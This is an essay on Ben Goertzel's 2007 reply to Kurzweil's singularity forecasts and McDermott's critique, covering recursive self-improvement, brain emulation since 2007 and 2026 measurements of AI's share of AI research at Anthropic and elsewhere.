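# Ben Goertzel's 2007 review of Kurzweil's singularity forecasts and McDermott's critique

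## The three texts and the forecast in dispute

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast that machines would match human intelligence by 2029, and that by 2045 technological progress would become too fast for people to follow or predict, a point he called the Singularity. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, attacked the book in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in December 2006. In December 2007 the same journal published an answer to both texts by the American computer scientist Ben Goertzel, *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*. The dispute is about how such machines might come about, how soon, and whether Kurzweil had good reasons for his dates.

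### The book, the review and the reply

Kurzweil came to forecasting through inventing. In the prologue to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he recalls deciding in the 1970s that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong. He began to model technology trends so that he could design for the components and markets that would exist when a product went on sale. He based two earlier books of predictions on these models. In July 2006, he told a meeting of senior AI researchers why they could be confident that a machine would be able to pass for human in conversation within 25 years, according to notes on the talk by Chao and Aggarwal (2006) in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*.

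McDermott's reply to the book, *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006), came five months after that talk. It is seven pages long, and Goertzel's answer to it is thirteen. McDermott had earned his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and joined the Yale faculty in 1976. His research dealt largely with planning, the branch of AI in which a program works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Beecher & Bennett's obituary, *Drew V. McDermott* (2022), also mentions *Mind and Mechanism*, his book on meaning and consciousness.

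Both pieces appeared in issues made up largely of reviews. The journal's December 2005 issue began with an introduction to a "Special Review Issue", according to the online computer science bibliography dblp in *Artificial Intelligence, Volume 169* (2005), and the journal published similar issues in the next two years. In the 2006 issue, McDermott's article follows reviews of books on computer-composed music and the mathematical theory of universal AI, according to dblp (2006). The 2007 issue opens with a symposium on Margaret Boden's history of cognitive science, to which Noam Chomsky and Daniel Dennett contributed. Goertzel's essay comes near the end, after a long piece by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus on the failures of AI. It is followed by two short articles, one by John McCarthy, a founder of the field, on the way to human-level AI, and one by McDermott, according to dblp's *Artificial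 Intelligence, Volume 171* (2007).

McDermott's objections appear below as Goertzel quotes them. The account of Goertzel's article follows a manuscript copy and the page-by-page summary by Proulx (2007).

### From faster computers to 2045

Kurzweil bases his forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that evolutionary processes, including technology, use the products of one stage to build the next, so their pace grows exponentially, multiplying by a constant in each period, whereas linear growth adds a constant. He thinks people underestimate such growth because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. He gives the example of a lake whose lily pads double in number every few days. They cover less than 1 percent of the water when the owner goes on holiday. By the time the owner returns, seven more doublings have multiplied them by 128, and they cover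 the whole lake.

The argument then goes as follows:

1. Computing power grows exponentially, doubling about every year. Kurzweil, in a set of questions and answers about the book, puts the functional equivalent of a human brain at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that figure around 2010 and a $1,000 machine to reach it by 2020.
2. Brain scanning improves in the same way, with resolution in space and time also doubling each year. In 2005 researchers had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. Kurzweil expected effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s.
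3. By the end of the 2020s, then, engineers have both the hardware and the software to reproduce human intelligence, and a computer passes the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart.
4. A machine at that level can read and change its own design. Each improved version makes the next improvement faster, a process called recursive self-improvement, until people without enhanced brains can no longer keep up. Kurzweil dates this to 2045.

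Publicity for Kurzweil's 2024 sequel still gives the end of the decade for the first event and 2045 for the second.

The second step differs from most forecasts about AI in that it doesn't depend on the prospects of expert systems or neural networks. Hardware is "necessary but not sufficient", Kurzweil wrote, and in 2005 nobody had a program that came near general human ability. But the brain is already a working design. If scanners can record it in enough detail, and computers can run the result, then human-level AI arrives by 2029 even if every AI method in use in 2005 fails.

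Kurzweil's own statements are somewhat softer than that. Asked whether people would simply copy a human brain into a supercomputer, he answered that he would rather speak of "a full understanding of the methods of the human brain", which would give AI researchers more techniques to use. In the 2006 talk, as Chao and Aggarwal recorded it, he listed ordinary AI research and brain science as converging sources of what he called templates of intelligence. He also argued that the brain is manageable because the human genome compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes, so the design that produces a brain must be far simpler than the connections in the finished organ. The claim that engineers could run a copy of a brain differs from the claim that scientists would understand one, and one of McDermott's objections concerns that difference.

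Kurzweil gets the date 2045 from a calculation about computer hardware, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs with page references. He starts from an estimate that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second, or 10¹⁶ for each of ten billion brains. On Kurzweil's figures, in the early 2030s $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world spends about $10¹² a year on computing, enough for a billion such purchases. One year's new machines therefore supply 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second, equal to the human total. By the mid-2040s $1,000 buys 10²⁶, so one year's new machines supply 10³⁵, a billion times the human total, and Kurzweil places the singularity at this point.

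Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes about thirty doublings, and the calculation allows roughly fifteen years for them. Computing would therefore have to double twice a year, whereas Kurzweil reported one doubling a year for 2005. He explains the faster rate by a second level of exponential growth, in which cheaper computing attracts more money for improving it and the growth rate itself rises. The inputs are also imprecise. In the questions and answers, Kurzweil says $1,000 will buy a thousand brains' worth of computation, or 10¹⁹ calculations per second, by 2030. That is a hundred times the figure in the reconstruction, a difference of nearly seven years at one doubling a year.

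AI Impacts found other gaps. Kurzweil gives no clear reason for placing the Singularity at a billionfold surplus over human brains rather than at parity in the early 2030s. He compares the machines built in a single year with all living human brains, though this probably changes the numbers little. The weak point of the 2029 forecast is software. Kurzweil offers evidence that knowledge of the brain is growing fast, but he never compares that growth with the growth of hardware or measures it in years, so a reader can't tell whether the software would be ready in time.

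Some people doubt that anyone can forecast technology. Kurzweil replied that individual projects are unpredictable but the overall trend is smooth, just as nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, but physicists can use the laws of thermodynamics to predict the behaviour of the whole gas very well. This argument works best for the price of computing, where he had more than a century of data. It works less well for brain science, because the resolution of scanners and the size of databases doubled every year there, and neither measures how much anyone understands.

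The word "singularity" predates this forecast. Mathematicians use it for a point where a quantity grows past every finite limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks toward zero, and astrophysicists use it for the centre of a black hole. Kurzweil traces its application to human history to the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism, an "intelligence explosion" in which a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote of a "technological singularity" in the 1980s and stressed that nobody could predict what would follow it. Kurzweil grants that the growth rates he forecasts stay finite, and that only people who had not merged with the technology would see a break in history. Unlike Vinge, he thinks people can already say a good deal about what would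 come afterward.

### The terms, and Goertzel's stake

Goertzel's article opens with the state of AI research in 2007. The field had been through several rounds of large promises and disappointment, and most researchers worked on narrowly defined problems. Goertzel and Kurzweil both call the resulting software narrow AI, meaning that it solves one kind of problem and cannot apply what it learned to another. Goertzel's example is a chess program that may play at grandmaster level but cannot play Shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, although a person who knew chess would have a head start in learning it. Kurzweil pointed to programs that read electrocardiograms, land aircraft and route telephone calls, and saw their spread as a sign that AI had recovered from its slump in the 1980s.

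Goertzel contrasts narrow AI with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that solves complex problems in many domains and transfers knowledge between them. The chess program doesn't meet this definition because it can't transfer knowledge. A bundle of a hundred narrow programs would fall short for the same reason, even though it would cover many domains.

Goertzel had helped to popularize the term "AGI". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of papers with the working title "Real AI", which he thought too provocative. The researcher Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" instead. Someone later told Goertzel that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 article. Goertzel has never claimed that the name is perfect. He points out that no real system will ever be totally general, since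 each will be better at some problems than at others.

Many of Goertzel's colleagues preferred to speak of human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across the range of mental tasks, and conferences on the subject were becoming more common. According to Proulx, Goertzel avoided the phrase for two reasons. Human minds may not be the smartest possible, so their level is an odd goal. It is also hard to say what "human level" would mean for a mind built quite differently from ours. A program might prove theorems better than any mathematician but understand jokes worse than a child, and there is no obvious way to average the two. This is less of a problem for Kurzweil's route than for other designs, because a faithful copy of a human brain would be at human level by construction.

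McDermott also had doubts about the phrase. *Level-headed*, his short contribution to the 2007 issue, argues that human-level intelligence is not a well-defined goal, because the milestones will keep moving as scientists learn more about thinking and computation. So the two opponents agreed that Kurzweil had put a date on something hard to define, but they drew different conclusions from that.

Kurzweil called it "strong AI". Goertzel rejected the term because the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a different idea, roughly that a computer running the right program really has a mind and doesn't just behave as though it had one. A person can deny that, as Searle did, and still expect machines to do everything people do. The term therefore risks making Kurzweil's forecast, which is about what machines will be able to do, sound like a claim about consciousness. Goertzel also had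 a lighter complaint, that the natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", which is an unkind description of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion.

Goertzel was not a neutral judge, because he was founder, chief executive and chief scientist of Novamente, a company trying to build AGI. According to Conscious Robots' *Ben Goertzel* (2008), the firm was founded in 2001 and had more than twenty staff, with clients including the defence contractor Northrop Grumman and the US Centers for Disease Control. Goertzel and Pennachin were the chief architects of its AI engine, one of the projects described in their collection *Artificial General Intelligence*, published at the end of 2006. A university profile from about 2008, UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*, adds that he was director of research at the Singularity Institute for AI, a nonprofit.

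Goertzel's commercial interest bears on one part of the article in particular. He offers an alternative to Kurzweil's brain-copying route in which AI learns inside online virtual worlds, which was Novamente's line of business. Digital Trends reported that the company expected to release virtual pets in 2008, starting with dogs and monkeys. This work gave Goertzel practical knowledge of the problem that neither Kurzweil nor McDermott had, and a reason to rate the approach's prospects highly. His commercial interest is less relevant to his replies to McDermott, because they defend the possibility of a route that Novamente was not taking.

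Goertzel concludes that Kurzweil describes one plausible path to human-level AI very well but is far more confident in it than the evidence allows. Goertzel also thinks McDermott's objections to that path mostly fail.

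## McDermott's objections and Goertzel's replies

Goertzel addresses five of McDermott's objections. They concern the lack of proof in Kurzweil's book, what scientists would learn by copying a brain, whether a human-level machine could improve beyond that level, how far it could go, and the book's effect on the public.

### Proof and likelihood

McDermott complains that Kurzweil gives no proof that a singularity is coming. Goertzel replies that Kurzweil never claimed to have one. Kurzweil claims that the singularity is likely, and nobody can prove a statement about future technology the way a mathematician proves a theorem.

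Goertzel is right that Kurzweil claims his forecasts are likely, not proven, but this reply doesn't help Kurzweil much. A claim of likelihood still needs evidence, and Kurzweil names two particular years on evidence that is good for hardware but weak for software. McDermott could drop the word "proof" and say that the evidence doesn't justify so much confidence. Goertzel reaches the same conclusion at the end of his article.

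The philosopher David Chalmers later made the case more cautiously. He published an argument for the singularity in 2010, and 26 commentaries followed, including one each from Kurzweil, Goertzel and McDermott. Replying to them, Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, restated his three premises:

1. There will be AI at human level before long.
2. If there is, AI above human level will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI above human level, there will soon be AI as far beyond the smartest people as people are beyond a mouse.

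"Before long" means roughly within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise is also conditional on no catastrophe, shortage of resources or lack of interest getting in the way. Chalmers set out the argument this way so that a sceptic would have to say which premise was false. The argument doesn't support Kurzweil's dates of 2029 or 2045, which makes it much easier to defend.

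### Copying a brain without understanding it

Kurzweil's route to the singularity relies on brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a scanned brain on a computer. McDermott objects that scientists could do this without understanding intelligence, much as someone can photocopy a page of Chinese without being able to read it. He adds that a working copy would not even confirm computationalism, the thesis that a creature's computational state determines its mental state, regardless of hardware.

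Goertzel answers that researchers could inspect and alter a copy in ways they can't with a living brain. For example, they could record every simulated neuron at once, change one connection, restart the copy from the same moment and compare the two runs. Understanding would come after the copy, and Kurzweil's dates leave 16 years for it, from 2029 to 2045. Chalmers gave much the same answer to another sceptic, the engineer Igor Aleksander, who had argued that nobody could design a superhuman mind without complete self-knowledge. Chalmers thought brute-force emulation could produce human-level AI without much theory, and that the theory could follow once scientists had an emulation to experiment on.

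This is a good reply to the charge that a copy would teach nothing, but the point about the 16 years is weaker. Kurzweil got 2045 from a calculation about the price of computing, and he didn't estimate how long it would take to work out how a simulated brain thinks. The gap between his dates is therefore not evidence of whether 16 years would be enough.

Scientists may also need to understand a good deal about the brain before they can copy one. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued this in an article that AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes. A scan records how the parts of a brain are arranged, but to turn it into a running model, scientists have to know how each part behaves. Allen thought they knew little about this and that their knowledge wasn't growing exponentially. If he was right, Goertzel can't leave all the work of understanding the brain until after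 2029.

Kurzweil wanted engineers to learn the brain's methods, and he wrote in *One Half an Argument*, on Edge, that they need not model every neuron. Under that plan, scientists learn how each brain region works as they go, so McDermott's objection mostly does not apply. But the forecast then depends on how fast neuroscience advances.

McDermott seems to be right about computationalism. A working emulation would show that a computer can produce a person's behaviour, but computationalism is a claim about mental states, and a follower of John Searle could accept the behaviour and deny that the machine had a mind. A failed emulation would not refute computationalism either, since the scan might have missed something. Chalmers, who believes that suitable machines would be conscious, grants that the reasons for thinking so are not conclusive, and says the same of our reasons for thinking that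 other people are conscious. But Kurzweil's dates don't depend on whether the copy is conscious, because recursive self-improvement can begin if the copy can do the work of an AI researcher.

### The charge of circularity

McDermott next objects to the step from human-level AI to superhuman AI. Kurzweil says a machine at human level will improve its own design until it surpasses us. McDermott finds this circular. People have not managed to design anything smarter than themselves, so he argues that a machine that could do it would already have to be smarter than people, which is what Kurzweil is trying to explain.

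Goertzel replies that once one machine can do AI research as well as a good human researcher, it can be copied cheaply. A person needs some 25 years of upbringing and education to become a researcher, but a second machine needs only another computer and a copy of the software. A laboratory could soon have more researchers than the whole field employed before, and together they could make progress that the old field could not, even if none of them was better than a human researcher. If computing power doubled every year, the rate Kurzweil reported for 2005, the money that ran one copy in 2029 would run 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, in 2045.

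Faster hardware has a similar effect. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the hundreds of scientists of the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He would put this being many levels beyond us, even though it would think no better than those scientists, only about 158 million times as fast (the number of seconds in five years).

The step isn't circular, because a large or fast group can design things that no member could design alone. It is less clear how much the extra researchers would add. Copies of one researcher would share the same blind spots, so a million of them would probably have fewer different ideas than a million people. They would also have to share computers for their experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* includes one researcher's guess that the people doing the work would have to become about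 five times as fast for AI progress to double.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives one reason for such a gap. If a share p of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the research as a whole goes only about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed. Anthropic met this limit as its AI model Claude wrote more of the company's code, and human review of that code became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Goertzel's copies would escape the limit only if they could take over every part of the work, including judging what is worth doing.

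### Improvement "without limit"

Kurzweil writes that machines will improve themselves without limit. McDermott answers that nobody knows any principles of intelligence that would support this. To improve forever, a machine would apparently need a theory of intelligence that held at every level, including levels far above its own.

Goertzel drops the words "without limit" and defends a more modest claim. He imagines a chain of minds, M1, M2, M3 and so on, each smart enough to build the next. M1 needs to know only how to build M2, which will work out how to build M3. He compares this to the scientific community, which has kept improving its methods although no generation of scientists had a theory of all possible science. A physicist in 1700 couldn't have designed a particle accelerator, but could teach students who went a little further.

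Goertzel answers McDermott's demand for universal principles with the chain, since no single mind in it needs them. But he doesn't show that the chain goes very far. Suppose M1 scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and builds an M2 that scores 110. If every later gain is half the one before, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. They add up to 10 / (1 − ½) = 20, so the scores approach 120 but never pass it. If each mind instead scores 10 percent higher than its builder, the score after n steps is 100 × 1.1ⁿ, which grows without limit.

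| Steps completed | Each gain half the last | Each gain 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 115 | 121 |
| 3 | 117.5 | 133.1 |
| 10 | 119.98 | 259.4 |
| 50 | just under 120 | 11,739 |

In both columns, every mind builds a smarter one, as Goertzel requires. The columns are identical after one step, so nobody could tell from the first success which chain they were in.

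Goertzel's argument also leaves open how long each step in the chain takes. If the first 10 percent gain takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the last, ten steps take 1,023 years. If each takes half as long as the last, infinitely many steps take only two years in total, which would be a singularity in the mathematical sense. Supporting Kurzweil's date of 2045 requires a reason to think that the gains won't shrink and the steps will stay short.

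McDermott returned to this point six years after his review, in his *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012). In a passage that Chalmers quotes, he called the argument unsound because a series of ever smaller increases "will reach a limit", as in the middle column of the table. Chalmers answered that his definitions ruled this out because they required each gain to be at least some fixed positive amount. With a minimum gain of 1 point, for example, the score passes 120 after at most 21 steps and continues upward. This answers the formal complaint, but someone who doubts that the gains hold up can instead doubt that there will always be a next machine that meets the definition.

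Chalmers openly acknowledged that the matter depended largely on his proportionality thesis, that a given increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. He was a little disappointed that no commentator had taken it up. He also passed on a parody suggested by a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. If we could train a superteacher, better than every existing teacher at teaching anything, it could train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people expect one, and a likely reason is that a teacher who is 10 percent better than a colleague doesn't produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching. Designing machines may be different, but that has to be shown. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2022) argues that nobody has shown it, and that the philosophical defences of the singularity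 hypothesis rest on implausible assumptions about growth.

McDermott made a second argument in 2012, in a companion report titled *Theorem (informal statement)*. Chalmers had appealed to "extendible" methods, which are ways of building AI that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. McDermott argued that no such methods exist unless P = NP, meaning that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Whether P = NP is an open question, but most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. In McDermott's version, the program produced at each step had to quickly solve every problem up to a certain size in a notoriously hard class, and that size grew from step to step.

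That is far more than an intelligence explosion requires. In a book chapter defending the idea, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied that a program need only improve itself until it vastly outperforms people, who can't solve those problems quickly either. Muehlhauser later reported that he had sent McDermott this rebuttal and that McDermott agreed with it, but that it didn't answer everything in McDermott's paper. Chalmers separately objected that McDermott had misread the role of extendible methods. Chalmers said they mattered only for the short step from human level to somewhat above it, and that a small amount of extension was enough for that.

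By then the two sides disagreed less than the tone of the 2006 review suggests. McDermott allowed that AI above human level might exist, and said it would be surprising if the lowest level of intelligence able to produce a civilization were also the highest possible. He still doubted the progress from there to minds as far above ours as ours are above those of mice. Neither the chain of minds nor Chalmers's definitions settles that question.

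### Hype

McDermott's remaining objection is that Kurzweil feeds hype about AI. After the field's earlier disappointments, researchers had reason to worry about this.

Goertzel welcomed the publicity because he wanted mainstream AI to take up general intelligence again, and he thought public excitement about the prospect would help. As Proulx summarizes the argument, other sciences accept distant goals, such as a unified theory in physics, gene therapy in medicine or quantum computing, and AI had no good reason to treat its own as marginal.

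Goertzel's judgment is least independent in this reply, because his company stood to gain from any new interest in AGI. He also does not address the difference between publicizing a goal and publicizing a date. Physicists can promote unified theories for decades without missing a deadline, but a forecast that names 2029 can be proven wrong publicly, which would embarrass researchers who never endorsed it.

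McDermott later gave another reason for wanting less talk of the Singularity. He thought environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war deserved more attention. Chalmers replied that a topic can be less important than another and still be important. He thought even a 1 percent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it.

### AI research by AI in 2026

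In 2007 nobody could test the charge of circularity, because no program did the work of an AI researcher. By 2026 AI systems were doing a large part of that work at the leading companies, and people had made several attempts to measure the effect.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes an index of how much AI research and development AI itself performs. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the calculation in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By this measure, Claude led about 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent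 in February. Leading means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

The rise is steep, but the grades come from the company's own model, and a share of tasks doesn't measure speed. At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code, yet in October 2026 the laboratory reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt. Its internal index of capability had kept rising at a steady rate. The following month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The newspaper explains the term as AI helping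 scientists to design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than a machine redesigning itself. The October report is better evidence for the period it covers because it rests on a measurement and the November remark doesn't.

The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about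 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, AI's help alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier pace.

The number warrants caution. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and, METR states, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even so, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

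This evidence counts heavily against McDermott's charge of circularity. He held that a machine must already exceed people before it can help to produce something beyond them. The systems at Anthropic did not exceed its researchers overall, and METR found that they could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own, but they still sped up the development of better systems. Improvement can therefore begin below human level, with people supplying what the machines lack. This is an easier start than Goertzel's, which relies on copies of human-level researchers.

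Nobody has yet tried Goertzel's own version, because the human-level researcher he wanted to copy doesn't fully exist. One sign of progress is that, according to Anthropic figures reported in The Next Web, Claude's choice of the next step at difficult points in real research sessions matched or beat the human's 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 percent the previous November. But METR found a weakness in the same area later in the year. In tests that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They were strongest at coding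 and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train them on the result.

One would also expect a doubling of pace at one company early in either column of the table above. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but a year is a short period in which to judge whether gains will shrink. A workshop of AI researchers and policy specialists had already considered the problem, and Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) reported in *When AI Builds AI* that an intelligence explosion might be hard to detect or to rule out in advance.

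## Two routes to human-level AI, and the one that was taken

Goertzel's replies to McDermott show at most that Kurzweil's future is possible. To compare it with other futures, Goertzel uses scenario analysis, a planning method in which people describe several detailed futures instead of making one prediction. He thinks the method suits AI because the subject is so uncertain. In Proulx's summary, AI researchers, technology pundits, and business and social leaders would pool their knowledge and intuition to fill in the details of each scenario.

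Goertzel groups the scenarios into three families:

1. Steady incremental progress. Narrow AI grows broader by degrees until it amounts to general intelligence, perhaps over centuries.
2. Dead end. Research stalls, and human-level AI doesn't arrive.
3. AGI-based Singularity. Someone builds an AGI, and rapid change follows.

The third family has six variants. In the Skynet scenario machines turn on people, while in the Kurzweil scenario people merge with them. In Sysop, an AI runs the world much as an administrator runs a computer network. In Coherent Extrapolated Volition, an AI acts on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. In AI Big Brother and Singularity Steward, AGI systems work closely with human society.

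Kurzweil's book develops only one of these variants. The families don't specify how to build the machine, but Goertzel discusses two ways, copying the human brain and teaching an AI in a virtual world.

### Copying the brain

Goertzel reduces Kurzweil's route to four steps:

1. Scan human brains in detail.
2. Turn the scans into emulations that run on computers.
3. Study the emulations to learn how intelligence works.
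4. Use that knowledge to build AGI systems that can improve themselves.

McDermott's doubts about understanding a copied brain concern the third step. Goertzel values the first two as an existence proof, an argument that something can exist, whether or not it gives a practical way to get it. The brain already works, so a good enough copy should too. Goertzel (2007), in a talk early that year, considered the objection that the brain might depend on large-scale quantum effects. He answered that engineers would then need a quantum computer instead of an ordinary one, but the argument would still hold. An AI that people design themselves has no such guarantee, because the designers may not be smart enough.

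The brain route is also easier to extrapolate. Kurzweil could extend his curves for computing and scanning, but nobody can predict in the same way when someone will have a good idea. Still, Goertzel did not think the more predictable route was the most likely to reach human-level AI first. In the talk, he said that scientists did not understand higher cognition at all, and that computer scientists could go much faster if they didn't have to wait for neuroscientists to map the brain.

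His example of progress in emulation is IBM's 2007 simulation of "half a mouse brain", which ran at a tenth of real speed and had largely random connections between its simulated neurons. Modha (2007), one of the IBM researchers, reports in *Towards real-time, mouse-scale cortical simulations* that the team used a supercomputer with 4,096 processors to simulate 8 million neurons with 6,300 connections each. The machine's terabyte of memory left about 20 bytes for each of the roughly 50 billion connections.

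"Half a mouse brain" was a generous description, because eight million is the number of neurons in one side of a mouse's cortex, the brain's outer layer. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), puts a million neurons at about 1 percent of a mouse's brain, so IBM had simulated about 8 percent. The wiring was a bigger problem. The simulated connections could strengthen or weaken with use, as real ones do, but they started from what Modha called a "synthetic pattern", so the simulation contained nothing that a particular mouse had learned.

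Modha (2007) announced in *Supercomputing 2007* that by November 2007, a month before Goertzel's review appeared, IBM had moved on to rat-scale simulations at close to real time. Better computing had largely solved the speed problem in nine months, but it could not supply the wiring, which someone has to read from a real brain.

### Brain emulation since 2007

To map how neurons connect, researchers preserve a dead brain chemically and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. They photograph the slices under an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its errors. The resulting map of every neuron and connection is called a connectome.

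In September 2026 scientists published the connectome of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date. It covers 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly half a million times as many. Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammal brains. The largest piece of mouse brain in the 2025 survey was a cubic millimetre of cortex with about 120,000 neurons, or 0.2 percent of the brain. A similar piece of human cortex contained some 16,000 identified cells, and people had fully checked 104 of them.

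The cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 a neuron, a mouse brain of 100 million neurons would still cost $10 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are also larger and harder to trace than fish neurons.

A connectome alone isn't enough to run a brain. Electron microscopes show which neurons connect but very little of the chemistry that determines how strongly one affects another. Paul Allen raised this difficulty against Kurzweil. Scientists can fill some of the gap by recording living brains, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet captured every electrical pulse from 90 percent of the neurons in any animal, even a worm with a few hundred. They estimate that the data rate of neural recordings has grown about a hundredfold since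 2008, which is a doubling every two and a half years. Kurzweil expected the resolution of brain scanning to double every year, which would have increased it about 130,000-fold over the same 17 years. The two measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is very large.

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems demonstrated a simulation of a fly's brain based on a complete map. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the company connected the brain's 139,255 simulated neurons to a simulated body, which walked, turned and groomed its antennae. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses charge, and fires when its total passes a threshold. The simulated fly cannot form memories, because the model has no rules for changing its connections. IBM's simulation had 57 times as many neurons and could change its connections, but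 its wiring was invented. Emulating a human brain would require both real wiring and the ability to learn, at a vastly larger scale.

In November 2026, researchers at Stanford announced a plan to build a "digital twin" of the human brain by training a model on data they will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful. Even if it works, the model may not be an emulation as Zanichelli and colleagues use the word. They reserve it for a model that behaves like a brain because it reproduces the brain's internal processes. Their counterexample is a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary.

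All this supports Goertzel's view that brain emulation would probably not come first, but it doesn't show that emulation can't work. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, by the survey's estimate, so progress might have been faster with more effort. Goertzel also suggested in his 2007 talk that AGI might arrive by another route and then help scientists map the brain. Less general AI programs already help with this mapping, and those that trace neurons account for much of the fall in cost.

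### A crowd of talking parrots

Goertzel's alternative was virtual embodiment, which meant giving an AI a body in a simulated world where it could act and learn from people. His company, Novamente, had started on a small scale, and Goertzel said only three people worked on the project full time. Early in 2007, the company's software controlled a humanoid figure in a world made with a video game engine, and a human teacher controlled another figure. The teacher could chat with the AI, play fetch, or hide an object to see whether the AI remembered that it still existed.

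One teacher can teach only so much, and in the review Goertzel proposes to use a crowd:

1. Developers release millions of talking parrots into online worlds such as Second Life, where people meet, build and trade through animated figures called avatars. Every parrot has its own memories and habits.
2. The parrots share a knowledge base, so a phrase that one parrot picks up from one user can become available to all of them.
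3. Users reward parrots for using language correctly, and the software adjusts to earn more rewards.
4. The parrots learn words together with actions. A parrot hears "fetch the ball" while someone throws a ball, and can try fetching it.
5. Developers move on to humanoid characters, such as babies, which explore the world and ask people for information that helps them reach their goals.

Goertzel acknowledged that these characters would lack the inborn biases that help a child learn. He expected thousands of teachers to make up for that.

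Goertzel explained the scheme's practical advantages to a blogger in UgoTrade's *Artificial General Intelligence in Second Life* (2007). Robots were expensive and slow to work with, and characters in ordinary video games did not need to be very adaptable. In a virtual world, bodies were cheap and users would teach the AI for free. They might even pay to do so, for instance to send a virtual baby to school. About a quarter of the AI's processing would have to run on central servers, and the users' own computers could do the rest.

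A million parrots that each heard 10,000 words a day would together hear about 3.7 trillion words a year. That is a respectable amount by today's standards, since developers now train large language models on trillions of words. But Second Life had only about 3.4 million registered residents in February 2007, and most people with an account are not logged in at any given moment. Goertzel's plan needed many more people in virtual worlds. He supposed that the internet would be largely three-dimensional by 2015, but most people still use it through flat pages and apps. Second Life still exists, and is one of eight social virtual worlds in a comparison that Schultz (2026) obtained from an AI model.

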